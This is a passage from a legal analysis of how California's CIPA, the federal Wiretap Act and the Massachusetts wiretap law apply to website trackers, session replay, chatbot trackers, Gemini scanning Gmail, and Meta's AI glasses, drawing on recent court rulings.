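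Judge Bumatay reached the same result for a different reason. Contract law lets people approve something after it happens, but CIPA grew out of the tort of invasion of privacy, and he knew of no California case that accepted later approval as a defence to that tort.

A company can easily follow this rule by not running the script until the visitor agrees. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Timing Is Everything* recommends a pop-up box or a "cookie wall", which blocks the site until the visitor makes a choice.

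The harder cases involve visitors who never click on anything. The *Javier* judges did not decide whether a visitor can consent implicitly, for example by using a site whose privacy policy describes the recording. Two federal trial judges in California ruled differently on consent within two days in October 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* (2026). In *Perez v. Romantix Online*, Judge Noël Wise dismissed the CIPA claims because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that they were unaware of the practices in the site's privacy policy or had not agreed to them. In *Apaydin v. Move*, Judge Percy Anderson refused to treat Facebook's terms of service as proof of consent when the complaint denied it.

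Part of the difference comes from the documents, since a website's own policy is better evidence of what its visitors knew than the terms of a separate social network. But the judges also treated the plaintiffs' denials of consent differently. Wise expected the plaintiffs to give reasons, while Anderson accepted the denial for the time being.

A consent banner can also count against a company. The plaintiff in *Casillas v. Six Flags* alleges that the theme park company let outsiders place tracking technology even after the plaintiff expressly rejected cookies. Judge Consuelo Marshall refused to dismiss the case in December 2025. If the allegation is true, Six Flags would have been better off without a banner, because clicking "reject" plainly rules out the implied consent that merely browsing might have given.

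### When a click has contents

CIPA gives "contents" the same meaning as the Wiretap Act does. A phone number is not contents, but a web address is harder to classify because it identifies the page to fetch and may also reveal what the visitor is reading about. The Ninth Circuit has said that an address containing a search term can be contents, but one containing only basic identification and address information is not.

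The trial judge in *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's, LLC* dismissed the suit, holding that the details captured by session replay were not the contents of communications. The Ninth Circuit revived the CIPA claim in 2025. It held that the complaint alleged real-time capture of the contents of Mikulsky's communications, not just information about their characteristics. The short opinion does not list those contents, but the complaint mentioned names, addresses, credit card details and product choices.

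The law firm Duane Morris (2025) sees the decision as pushing back against comparing session replay to watching a customer walk round a shop. That comparison suits mouse movements and scrolling but not a card number, which a shopper types for the shop to read. But two months later, in the Ninth Circuit's *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), different judges used the comparison to hold that a woman browsing for pet food had suffered no injury that would let her sue in federal court.

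*Mikulsky* gives website owners a good reason to hide typed text from their replay vendor. Typed text is the material easiest to call the contents of a communication, and staff can still see where visitors get stuck without it.

Hiding the text visitors type does not protect their privacy if the page addresses are revealing. A woman suing as Jane Doe, who was diagnosed with anorexia in 2021, visited the website of Eating Recovery Center, which treats eating disorders, in June 2022. The site used the Meta Pixel, which sent Meta the address of each page she opened, the time she spent there, the page she had come from and some of her clicks.

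In the Northern District of California's *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria held that the addresses and the data attached to them were contents. They showed that Doe had researched anorexia, looked at treatment options and locations, and opened a self-assessment form. Together they conveyed "a significant possibility that Doe had anorexia".

Other judges have disagreed on whether such data count as contents, for instance where the data were encrypted or hard to pick out among lines of code, according to Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Donoho and colleagues in *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA "In-Transit" Liability for Common Website Advertising Technology*.

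### "In transit" and a gap of 0.2 seconds

In 1967 an eavesdropper without a recorder had to listen to a call as it happened. Replay software keeps a copy of everything, and it may be weeks before anyone looks at it.

Some judges think a vendor meets the in-transit requirement by copying a message at nearly the same moment the website receives it, while others think the vendor must also read the message at that moment. Judge Charles Breyer took the second view in *Torres v. Prudential Financial* and granted summary judgment to the defendants in April 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The vendor had intercepted visitors' communications and stored them on a server, but it had not read them or tried to read them in transit.

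Breyer had also set out the capability test in the 2023 *Javier* ruling, and his two decisions are consistent. The test decides whether a vendor is an outsider, but an outsider violates the clause on reading only if it reads the message, or tries to, while the message is in transit.

Six months later Judge Chhabria followed Breyer in Doe's case, "albeit without a great deal of confidence". Both sides agreed that the Pixel sent its data to Meta about 0.2 seconds after Doe's browser sent the same action to the website. The data travelled in encrypted pieces, which Meta had to receive and reassemble before it could use them. By then Doe's message to Eating Recovery Center had arrived.

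Meta's software filters page addresses before storing them, to remove details it doesn't want to keep. Doe argued that this filtering was a kind of reading. The judge thought it was more like sorting mail, because reading requires "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning" of a message. He admitted the result was strange, since Meta would be doing much the same thing whether its copy arrived just before or just after the original.

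The judge had suggested a better argument for Doe. Section 631 also punishes an attempt to learn a message's contents while it is in transit, and copying a message to study it later might be such an attempt. Doe adopted this argument, and the judge called it plausible but rejected it for two reasons. Copying and keeping a message looks like the recording that section 632 already forbids, so the wider reading would make section 632 largely redundant online. And because CIPA is a criminal law, the rule of lenity favours the narrower reading.

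ArentFox Schiff makes a point similar to the first of these, arguing that website plaintiffs present section 632 claims as section 631 claims because they could never show that their visits were confidential. But the two sections overlap only partly, because section 632 covers only confidential communications and section 631 applies only to outsiders. Section 631 also protects a message that "is being sent from, or received at" any place in California. Judge Chhabria quoted those words without discussing them, and a later court could hold that a website is still receiving a message a fraction of a second after the visitor sends it.

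Lenity is the more persuasive reason, though the California Supreme Court declined to apply it to section 632.7 in *Smith v. LoanMe*. Judge Chhabria called CIPA's language "a total mess" and said companies could not tell whether their online business would make them liable. He urged the Legislature to rewrite the law and said that until it did, courts should generally choose the narrower reading.

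Eating Recovery Center won even though its website told visitors that their communications were "100% confidential" and that it would "NEVER share or sell" their personal information. Doe began seeing Facebook ads from the company and other mental health services on the day she first visited the site. The company's promises made no difference to her claim under section 631 of CIPA, which depended on when Meta could read the data. Her other claims also failed. In a separate order, the judge held that she was not a "patient" under California's medical privacy law and that there was no evidence of unjust enrichment.

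Plaintiffs can still get past a motion to dismiss by alleging a different sequence of events. In June 2026 another judge in the same district, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, let a suit over the Meta Pixel continue against the online pharmacy Express Scripts. Jonathan Lynch, who brought the suit, had alleged that Meta learned the contents of his communications before Express Scripts did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). Doe lost after the parties had produced evidence about how the Pixel works, and Lynch may face the same evidence.

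If other judges adopt the view in *Torres*, a vendor can collect every keystroke, keep the recordings for years and study them later without breaking the clause on reading. A vendor whose AI interprets messages as they arrive is at greater risk, as Google found when its call-centre software transcribed calls live. Yet live analysis that a vendor deletes at once probably threatens privacy less than a permanent archive. Section 632 could cover the archive, but only if the visitor could reasonably expect that nobody was recording.

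### A vendor that could read the chat

Nora Gutierrez used her iPhone to send messages through the chat window on the website of Converse, the shoe company. The software company Salesforce helped run the chat. Gutierrez sued Converse, alleging that it had helped Salesforce eavesdrop on her messages. The trial judge granted Converse summary judgment because Salesforce had encrypted the messages in transit and stored them on password-protected servers.

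The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025). Gutierrez had argued that Salesforce must have had access to the chats because it added the encryption and because a spreadsheet allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. The judges said this showed, at best, that Salesforce "could read" the messages. Section 631 requires that it read them or tried to.

This ruling limits how much the capability test helps plaintiffs. They can survive a motion to dismiss by quoting a vendor's terms of service, then lose because they can't prove that the vendor read anything. The ruling also benefits vendors that make customers' messages hard for their own staff to open. It helps a company like ConverseNow less, because its software has to work out what a caller wants in order to take the order, and that probably counts as trying to understand the message.

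Gutierrez also relied on the first clause of section 631, which forbids tapping a telephone or telegraph line. Two of the three judges rejected this argument for lack of evidence that Salesforce had made an unauthorised connection through any telephone equipment. The third, Judge Jay Bybee, wrote separately that the first clause does not apply to the internet. The clause refers to a "telegraph or telephone wire, line, cable, or instrument", and he did not think a message sent from a phone's web browser fitted those words as legislators understood them in 1967. He added that the Legislature had updated other parts of CIPA for newer technology but never section 631, and that it was not the court's job to do so.

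Most federal trial judges in California agree with Bybee about the first clause. His argument from the text does not apply to the clause on reading, because that clause does not mention telephones. His argument from the Legislature's silence does apply, and Judge Chhabria used a version of it three months later.

Bybee also suggested that plaintiffs stretch section 631 because it offers $5,000 per violation, while the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 offers $750. He thought the newer law probably covered Gutierrez's complaint. That seems doubtful, because the provision he cited lets people sue when a business's poor security exposes their data. Nobody stole the messages of Converse's customers, which the company chose to send through Salesforce.

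### Suing the website's owner

The judges who decided *Gutierrez* heard two session replay appeals on 10 June 2025. One was Mikulsky's. In the other, Dacia Thomas alleged that the pizza chain Papa John's had recorded her online order, including her payment information. The chain used software from FullStory, which allegedly "fingerprinted" visitors and linked them to their visits to other websites, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*.

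In *Thomas v. Papa John's International, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit judges ruled against Thomas, who had accused Papa John's itself of eavesdropping. They applied the rule from *Rogers v. Ulrich* that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation, and noted that she had not alleged that Papa John's had aided anyone else. Two days later they ruled for Mikulsky, whose complaint did accuse Bloomingdale's of aiding the software vendor. The two companies had allegedly used the same kind of software in much the same way, so the opposite results reflect how the lawyers drafted the complaints more than how the companies treated their customers.

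*Javier*, *Thomas*, *Mikulsky* and *Gutierrez* are unpublished memoranda, so they do not bind other judges. Bybee stressed this about *Javier*, although his own opinion has the same status. The trial court decisions in *Torres* and *Eating Recovery Center* do not bind other judges either. *Popa* is published and binds federal trial judges in the western states, but it concerns standing and leaves the meaning of section 631 open. In January 2026 Crowell & Moring was still waiting for appellate courts to explain how CIPA applies to website tools.

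Federal law makes it much harder to sue a website's owner. Subscribers sued the health insurer Blue Shield of California under the Wiretap Act for putting Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel on its website. In July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that the alleged disclosure of medical information could be highly offensive, but she dismissed the claim with permission to amend, according to MLex's *Federal Wiretap Act claim against Blue Shield dismissed by US federal judge* (2026). The plaintiffs themselves had alleged that Google and Meta did the intercepting. The judge held, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Peavy*, that the Act gives individuals no claim against a company that merely procures or helps with someone else's interception.

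She also found that the allegations that Blue Shield itself had used the intercepted data were too vague. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint, and in September Blue Shield was asking her to dismiss that one as well, according to MLex's *Blue Shield of Calif. files reply* (2026).

A federal judge in Washington state had applied the same rule in March to ZoomCare, whose medical booking site used Google Analytics. The plaintiff also invoked the crime-tort exception, arguing that ZoomCare had violated HIPAA, but she did not allege enough facts to support it, according to Bloomberg Law's *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (2026).

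Other federal claims have gone further. Judge Martínez-Olguín dismissed only part of the Wiretap Act claim against Express Scripts (Mealey's, *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy's Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims*, 2026). The same month, another judge let Chrome users pursue a Wiretap Act claim against Google (Mealey's, *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google*, 2026). Suing the company that received the data avoids the problem in the Blue Shield case, but that company can usually answer that the website agreed to the collection.

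California law removes both obstacles. Plaintiffs can sue the website's owner for aiding the vendor, and the owner's own consent is no defence. This helps explain why so many website suits rely on a California statute even when the defendant is based elsewhere.

### Massachusetts asks whether browsing is a communication

Massachusetts also requires every participant's consent, but its highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, ended a website suit before reaching the question of consent in *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024). Kathleen Vita alleged that two Boston hospitals had let Google and Meta track visitors to their websites. She had looked up doctors, symptoms and procedures for herself and her husband. The hospitals' privacy policies said that they did not share data about website activity with other organisations. She did not allege that anyone had intercepted medical records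 or messages to doctors.

The court ruled five to one for the hospitals, according to MediaPost's *Online Tracking Doesn't Violate Massachusetts Wiretap Law*. The Massachusetts law protects any "wire communication", and Justice Scott Kafker, writing for the majority, considered whether reading a website is a communication. The law defines how a wire communication travels but does not define "communication". Its examples involve conversations, telephones and telegraphs, and dictionary definitions support both readings. The legislative history concerns secret listening to conversations between people. Because some doubt remained and the law carries criminal penalties, the court applied the rule of lenity and resolved the doubt in the hospitals' favor.

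Justice Dalila Wendlandt dissented, arguing that the law covers "any communication" and is not "hopelessly ambiguous" (Insurance Journal, 2024). In her view, the websites were interactive places where patients dealt with the hospitals about their own medical needs. The majority replied that "any" describes the ways a communication can travel and does not define "communication" itself. It also found nothing in the complaints showing that the hospitals answered visitors individually in real time.

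The majority's distinction between people and websites is fairly easy to apply, but it produces odd results. The law protects a woman who phones a hospital to ask which doctors treat a certain illness, but not if she types the same question into the hospital's search box. The page she gets back may be the same for everyone, as the majority stressed, but she wrote the question herself.

The majority has the better argument on lenity. The law punishes a wilful interception with up to five years in prison, and nearly every commercial website uses tracking software. It would be surprising if legislators had made such a common practice a crime without saying so.

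The court stressed that the alleged tracking raised serious concerns and might violate other laws. In *SLC*, a Boston Bar Journal article, Berman and Peña (2025) likewise warn that businesses may still face liability. The two lawyers had filed a brief in the case on behalf of the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce.

The same visit can therefore have different legal protection in the two states:

| What the visitor does | California, section 631 | Massachusetts |
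|---|---|---|
| Sends a chat message to a human agent | Contents, but the vendor must also read it or try to | Protected |
| Types a name and card number into an order form | Contents, at least when a judge rules on the complaint | Unclear after *Vita* |
| Opens a page about a particular illness | Contents in *Eating Recovery Center*, though judges differ | Not protected |
| Scrolls and moves the mouse | Probably not contents | Not protected |

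It is unclear whether Massachusetts wiretap law covers order forms, because a shopper who fills one in sends personal details to a business, which is more like writing a letter than reading a page. Vita made no claim about such a form. The court said plainly that online chats "where actual people communicate with each other" are protected, but it did not have to decide whether the law also protects chats in which software replies to a human customer.

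## Can a chatbot, or an AI assistant inside an email account, eavesdrop on its own user?

When people type to ChatGPT or Grok, the chatbot's maker, OpenAI or xAI, looks like a party to the conversation, because users are writing to that company and expect its system to process every word. A party to a conversation cannot violate CIPA section 631 by listening to it. A retailer's chat window is different because shoppers are writing to the retailer, so the software company behind the window may count as an outsider.

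Plaintiffs have tried three ways around this problem. Some accuse the maker of letting advertising companies listen in, and others accuse it of using conversations for purposes they never accepted. A third group sues over assistants that process messages between the user and other people. This last approach has the most useful precedents, because judges ruled on automated email scanning a decade ago.

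### Advertising trackers on chatbot pages

*Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (May 2026), by the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity all used trackers from companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok. The first lawsuits had already begun. A plaintiff sued Perplexity, Meta and Google on 31 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026), but dropped the case on 1 May before any ruling. On 5 May Saje Lim sued OpenAI over Meta and Google trackers on ChatGPT's website, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). Lim withdrew the suit on 13 May, according to *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, by the blogger p4sc4l.

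On the same day, Amargo Couture of San Diego filed a similar suit, which is now the main test of the theory against OpenAI. In her *Class Action Complaint*, Couture says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances, and she accuses OpenAI of helping Meta and Google intercept what she typed, in breach of the Wiretap Act, CIPA sections 631 and 632, and California privacy law. The trackers allegedly sent conversation topics, email addresses and lasting identifiers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*. Couture used Facebook in the same browser and alleges that the Pixel also sent an ID number that anyone could use to find a person's Facebook profile.

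Austin Skaggs sued xAI a day later under the same federal and California statutes. Skaggs alleges that xAI gives every Grok conversation its own web address and shares those addresses with Google, Meta and TikTok. Anyone with the address can allegedly read the whole transcript, according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*.

This allegation sounds worse than Couture's, but it may fit the wiretap laws less well, because a company that used the address to open the transcript later would be reading a stored conversation, not one in transit. Skaggs would have a stronger claim if he showed that the trackers captured his questions as he sent them. He would also have to show that the advertising companies read the messages or tried to. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner points out that the IMDEA researchers conceded they did not yet have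 evidence of trackers reading conversations. ndurner thinks their evidence of exposed conversations is limited to Grok and some Perplexity settings.

OpenAI's main defence is consent. In July 2026 it asked the court to dismiss Couture's suit, arguing that she had accepted its privacy policy when she created an account and entered prompts, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). In August it was still urging Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the suit, arguing that its policies tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This could be a strong defence if the policy is as clear as OpenAI says. Couture can answer that users who read "third parties" think of contractors, not Facebook. Judge Donato accepted a similar point about the recorded notices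 in *Busby*.

xAI has already lost an argument about what its users agreed to. Its terms require people to sue in Texas, and it asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman, who also heard the Google Assistant case, to move Skaggs's suit there. She refused on 13 August 2026, as PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* describes. The sign-up page mentioned the terms in grey type at the bottom of a black screen, well away from the buttons. On the chat page, the notice was at the bottom while the box for typing was near the top. The judge thought that someone who opened an optional account and used it often should expect terms of some kind, but she held that xAI had not shown them clearly enough to bind Skaggs.

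The ruling did not address whether xAI disclosed any conversations, but it weakens a consent defence because the same line of grey type linked to the privacy policy. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, expects xAI to contest the decision on appeal but calls the design deficient "in easily avoidable ways". Requiring users to tick a box would probably have been enough.

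The federal claims against both companies also face the two obstacles that protect website owners. The first is one-party consent, because the chatbot's maker chose to install the trackers. The second is the rule against suing for procurement, which defeated the claim against Blue Shield.

Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, suggests that the Otter.ai ruling offers both clues and complications for the ChatGPT and Grok suits. The complication is probably that Otter recorded conversations between other people, whereas ChatGPT and Grok users are talking to OpenAI and xAI themselves. The reasoning against Otter so applies more naturally to Meta and Google than to OpenAI and xAI.

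### When the company uses its own logs

Wiretap law gives users little protection from the company they are writing to. Section 631 bans using a message only if it was illegally tapped or read, so a company that receives a message lawfully can train on it without breaking that section. Section 632 does apply to participants in a conversation, but ChatGPT users can usually see their old conversations listed on the screen, so they can hardly expect that they aren't being recorded.

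Even so, sixteen people identified by their initials sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 under the Wiretap Act, CIPA and an anti-hacking law, in another *Class Action Complaint*. A federal judge later dismissed a consumer privacy suit against the two companies, for the time being, because the complaint was "excessive" and full of unnecessary material, according to Law360's *Microsoft, OpenAI Beat Overstuffed Privacy Suit, For Now*.

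Two newer suits focus on what OpenAI told its users. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users alleged that OpenAI had misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Those reviewers are outsiders, but if they see chats only after OpenAI has stored them, they are not reading them in transit.

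In the other suit, filed on 13 October, a parent in Hawaii sued on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16, alleging that OpenAI trained its models on their conversations and that its terms of use are void for minors under California law. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint seeks a declaration and restitution for unjust enrichment. It does not appear to rely on wiretap law.

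*Rodriguez v. Google* suggests why plaintiffs might prefer claims other than wiretapping. Google had collected data from other companies' apps after users turned off a tracking setting. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed the section 631 claim, repeating that the law requires a third party to intercept a message during transmission (Inside Class Actions, *Court Grants Dismissal of Wiretapping and Contract Claims*, 2022). Other privacy claims went to trial, and in September 2025 a jury awarded the users about $425 million.

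### *Thele v. Google*

When Google's AI works inside a Gmail account, Google can't easily claim to be a party to the user's emails, because a user who writes to a friend is not writing to Google, which only carries the message.

Thomas Thele sued Google in 2025 over Gemini, its family of AI models. He alleges that Google at first required people to opt in to Gemini as one of its "smart features", then turned it on by default in Gmail, the messaging service Chat and the video-call service Meet. Thele says he never turned the setting on and was not told of the change. A Google spokesperson told *The Verge* that November that Google had not changed anyone's settings and does not use Gmail content to train Gemini.

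The complaint listed the kinds of information that Gemini could find in messages, including financial records, medical information, and political and religious affiliations, according to National Law Review. It did not identify particular messages. The claims relied on CIPA, on California's computer-access law, and on the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts access to messages a provider stores.

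In January 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone accessed their data or that they suffered harm (Clough, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*, 2026). Judge Noël Wise of the Northern District of California dismissed an amended version on 7 July for lack of standing. The plaintiffs had alleged that Gemini "could be used to track their data", but not that it had been. She observed that they had not noticed any sign of such use "via targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services" (Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026).

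She also held that they could not seek an injunction because they could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. Wen, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, which defends companies, thinks the ruling could apply widely to claims about what an AI tool is able to do.

The judge gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a new complaint, without deciding whether Gemini eavesdrops. The new complaint accuses Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan emails, messages and video chats while presenting it as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). The case was still pending on 22 October, when Bleicher and Landis wrote about it.

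Under the capability test, being able to use a message may be enough to make a company an outsider under section 631, but under the ruling, that ability alone is not an injury that lets a plaintiff sue in federal court. Judge Wise's requirement seems reasonable, since people who can't say that anything happened to their messages have a weak claim to damages. It is also hard on plaintiffs when the software works in the background, because only Google's records would show which emails Gemini processed. A plaintiff who had saved a Gemini summary of a message from a doctor would be in a much better position.

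### What the Gmail scanning cases decided

Google once scanned the text of emails to choose advertisements. In 2013, Judge Lucy Koh of the same court let most of the wiretap claims over this practice proceed in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*. Google argued that scanning was part of the ordinary course of its business, the exception that later protected RingCentral in *Lisota*. Koh read the exception as covering only interceptions that help to transmit the email or are incidental to transmitting it, which excluded choosing advertisements and building profiles of users. She also held that Google's terms had not told users clearly enough what it was doing.

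She let the claim under section 631 proceed but dismissed the one under section 632, because people who send emails know that the recipient will have a copy. In 2014 she refused to certify a class, since some users might have learned about the scanning from the news or from Google, and the court would have had to determine which users knew. Daniel Matera, who had no Gmail account but wrote to people who did, then brought a new suit, which she let proceed in 2016. Google announced in 2017 that it would stop using Gmail content to personalise advertisements, and the case settled without payments to class members.

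These rulings help Thele in one important respect, because Judge Koh did not require any evidence that a Google employee had read an email. In other ways, Gemini is harder to fit into them:

- The scanning for advertisements served Google, whereas a summary of a long email thread serves the person who receives it. A judge who followed *Lisota* could treat summaries as an ordinary part of a modern email service.
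- Google had scanned emails before they reached the recipient's inbox. An assistant that answers a question about last year's emails is working on stored messages, which the Ninth Circuit's reading of the Wiretap Act excludes.
- Google's terms now refer to AI features, so the dispute is more about a default setting than about silence.

The first difference could shrink. In October 2026 Google clarified that it may use information shared through a feature called Personal Intelligence to personalise advertisements, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026). Google does not use Gmail content for this by default, but users who connect their accounts to certain Google services can allow it. Their choice gives Google the consent it lacked in 2013, though it doesn't settle whether the people who email them have also consented.

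When Google analyses a message can matter more than what it does with it. In a similar case, Yahoo settled by agreeing to analyse emails for advertising only after they had reached the mailbox. This still allowed Yahoo to learn the same information about the same people, slightly later.

### Can software read?

Section 631 punishes anyone who "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message. Defendants can argue that these words describe what a mind does. A spam filter processes every word of every email, but few people would say that it reads them. If that processing counted as reading, nearly every email provider in California would be routinely committing a crime. The rule of lenity, which favors defendants when a criminal law is ambiguous, weighs against that interpretation.

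The law professor Bruce Boyden argued in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?* (2012) that interception under the Wiretap Act occurs only if a person could become aware of the contents. On his view, automated processing that leaves no record of the contents is not interception.

Plaintiffs have the stronger textual argument. Both section 631 and the Wiretap Act cover people who listen through machines, and the court in *Ribas* treated a mechanical listener like a human one. If the law required a human reader, a company could use software to summarise every phone call in the state and act on the summaries without legally eavesdropping.

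The plaintiffs' case is stronger against language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Gemini, than it was against older software. In *Eating Recovery Center*, Judge Chhabria distinguished trying to understand a message from merely sorting it. Software that writes an accurate summary of an email, or drafts a reply to it, has done much more than sort it. It would be odd to excuse the company on the ground that its model only does arithmetic on words, since the statute addresses what the company is trying to find out.

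It makes more sense to ask whether the company obtains anything from the message. When Gemini summarises an email for its recipient and Google keeps nothing, only the recipient has learned the contents. When Google keeps the summary, adds to a profile or trains on the text, it has obtained something even if no employee ever looks. Boyden's test would give the same result in many of these cases, because a stored summary is a record that a person could read. This approach would exempt spam filters, but it is close to the extension test, and a judge who prefers the capability test might reject it for the same reason as in *Javier*.

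### The people who write to a Gmail user

Someone who emails a Gmail user usually hasn't seen the recipient's settings. Under federal law this rarely matters, because the recipient's consent is enough. In 2014, Judge Koh dismissed the Wiretap Act claim against Yahoo because its users had accepted terms that disclosed the scanning. She allowed people who had emailed Yahoo users to proceed with their claim under California's section 631, because California requires everyone's consent.

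Google argued in the Gmail case that people who write to a business colleague cannot be surprised if the colleague's assistant opens the letter. Judge Koh was not persuaded that sending an email implies consent for anyone but the recipient to read it. The comparison fits Gemini better than it fit advertising, because the colleague's assistant works for the recipient. California law also lets a recipient show a message to anyone after it arrives.

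A sender therefore has little protection under section 631 against an assistant that summarises an email already in the inbox, unless a court decides that the message is still being "received". But if Gemini processes speech on a Meet video call as people talk, it looks much more like the second listener in *Ribas*. Section 632 could then apply too, because people on a private call may reasonably expect that nobody is recording it.

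Google could hardly ask every sender's permission before an email arrives, so judges may turn to implied consent. Most people know that providers filter spam, and many may soon assume that an AI assistant will process the emails they send. But by that reasoning, a company could create the public's consent by making the practice common.

Judge Wise's reason for refusing an injunction in *Thele*, that an account holder can switch Gemini off, also does not apply to a sister or a patient who writes to that account holder, because they have no such control. They would struggle to show what Gemini did with their messages, since they can't look inside the recipient's account. The class that Thele first proposed covered only people with Google accounts, so it left out anyone who writes to Gmail users solely from another provider.

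## How do the laws treat glasses, pendants and other devices that perceive all day?

Camera glasses can record a stranger across a train carriage who has never spoken to the wearer, whereas someone who emails a Gmail user has at least chosen to contact that person. The maker can get the wearer's agreement when it sells the glasses, but it has no practical way to ask everyone the wearer will meet.

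### What the devices capture

Meta and the eyewear company Luxottica sell the best-known camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley names. The wearer presses a button or says "Hey Meta" to take a photo or video, or to ask Meta's AI assistant about whatever is in view. Photos and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them, but contractors may review what the wearer shares with the assistant, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (*Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, 2026). *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc. COMPLAINT* (2026) alleges that audio and video pass from the glasses to the wearer's phone, then to Meta's cloud servers and to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya label footage for AI training.

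Meta's user notice, *AI GLASSES LEGAL*, covers deliberate and accidental activations, and any background sound during an exchange with the assistant. That sound can include other people's conversations.

Some recording pendants listen for much longer. Bee, which Amazon agreed to buy in 2025, captures conversations and turns them into summaries and reminders. Friend listens to the wearer's surroundings and sends messages to their phone as a kind of companion (Mitchell, 2026, *AI Wearables to Know*). The version described in *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* (Campbell, 2026) also has a speaker. Plaud sells voice recorders, which the owner usually switches on for a particular conversation.

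Assistants that record a computer screen capture other people's words too, because the screen shows their emails and chat messages. Microsoft's Recall takes frequent pictures of the screen so the user can search them later. It stores them on the user's computer, so Microsoft can argue that it has only supplied a tool, like the maker of Ulrich's tape recorder. A company that uploaded the pictures to its own servers would have a weaker argument.

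In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that wearers could later ask about what they had seen or heard. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Meta would not store the raw audio and footage, and that its executives had discussed leaving the recording light off. Meta does not comment on prototypes. The maker of such glasses could hardly use the defence that Google and Amazon raised over false activations, because it would have designed them to record all the time.

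### The suits over Meta's glasses

In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that Sama's workers had watched footage from Meta's glasses that showed people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex. Fortune (2026) describes a pair left on a bedside table that recorded a partner who had never agreed to be recorded. On 4 March, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles sued Meta and Luxottica in federal court in California.

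Bartone and Canu's first complaint relied on consumer protection, fraud and contract law and made no wiretap claim, according to Open Class Actions' *Meta Ray-Ban & Oakley AI Glasses Privacy Class Action* (2026). They said Meta had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without adequately telling buyers that contractors might watch their footage. A week later, *Canady v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) accused the companies of violating the Wiretap Act and CIPA. By late March the Bartone plaintiffs had also alleged, in Clarkson Law Firm's *Bartone v Meta and Luxottica first amended complaint* (2026), that Meta had intercepted users' communications.

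Wiretap law is a poor fit for the wearers' claims. A person who asks the glasses a question is talking to Meta, and Judge Lasnik held that Amazon is a party to the commands people deliberately give Alexa. Sama's workers are outsiders, but if they see only footage that Meta has already stored, they are not viewing it in transit. The wearers' real complaint is that Meta misled them about who would watch their footage, and consumer law fits that complaint better.

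On 31 August the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add a class of bystanders, who never bought or wore the glasses but allegedly appear in the recordings. The plaintiffs allege that no bystander had a chance to consent to Meta capturing, reviewing and labelling their faces and voices (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*). They also argue that someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to "the mass amalgamation of their data" or to inspection by people overseas (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). Judge Donato accepted much the same argument in *Busby*.

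Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them. It says it may review what people share with Meta AI, as many other companies do, and that it takes steps to filter out identifying information. Barnes & Thornburg expects the case to centre on Meta's argument that its terms and privacy policies disclose this review. Sama has said it is not aware of any workflow in which its staff review sexual content.

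The disclosure defence doesn't work against bystanders, who accepted no terms, but most will struggle to show that Meta has any footage of them. Similar gaps in the evidence hurt the plaintiffs in *Thele* and the unregistered Alexa users, and a stranger in the background of someone's video would find it even harder to prove they were recorded. People the wearer knows, such as the partner in the bedroom, probably have the best claims because they can find out what the glasses recorded.

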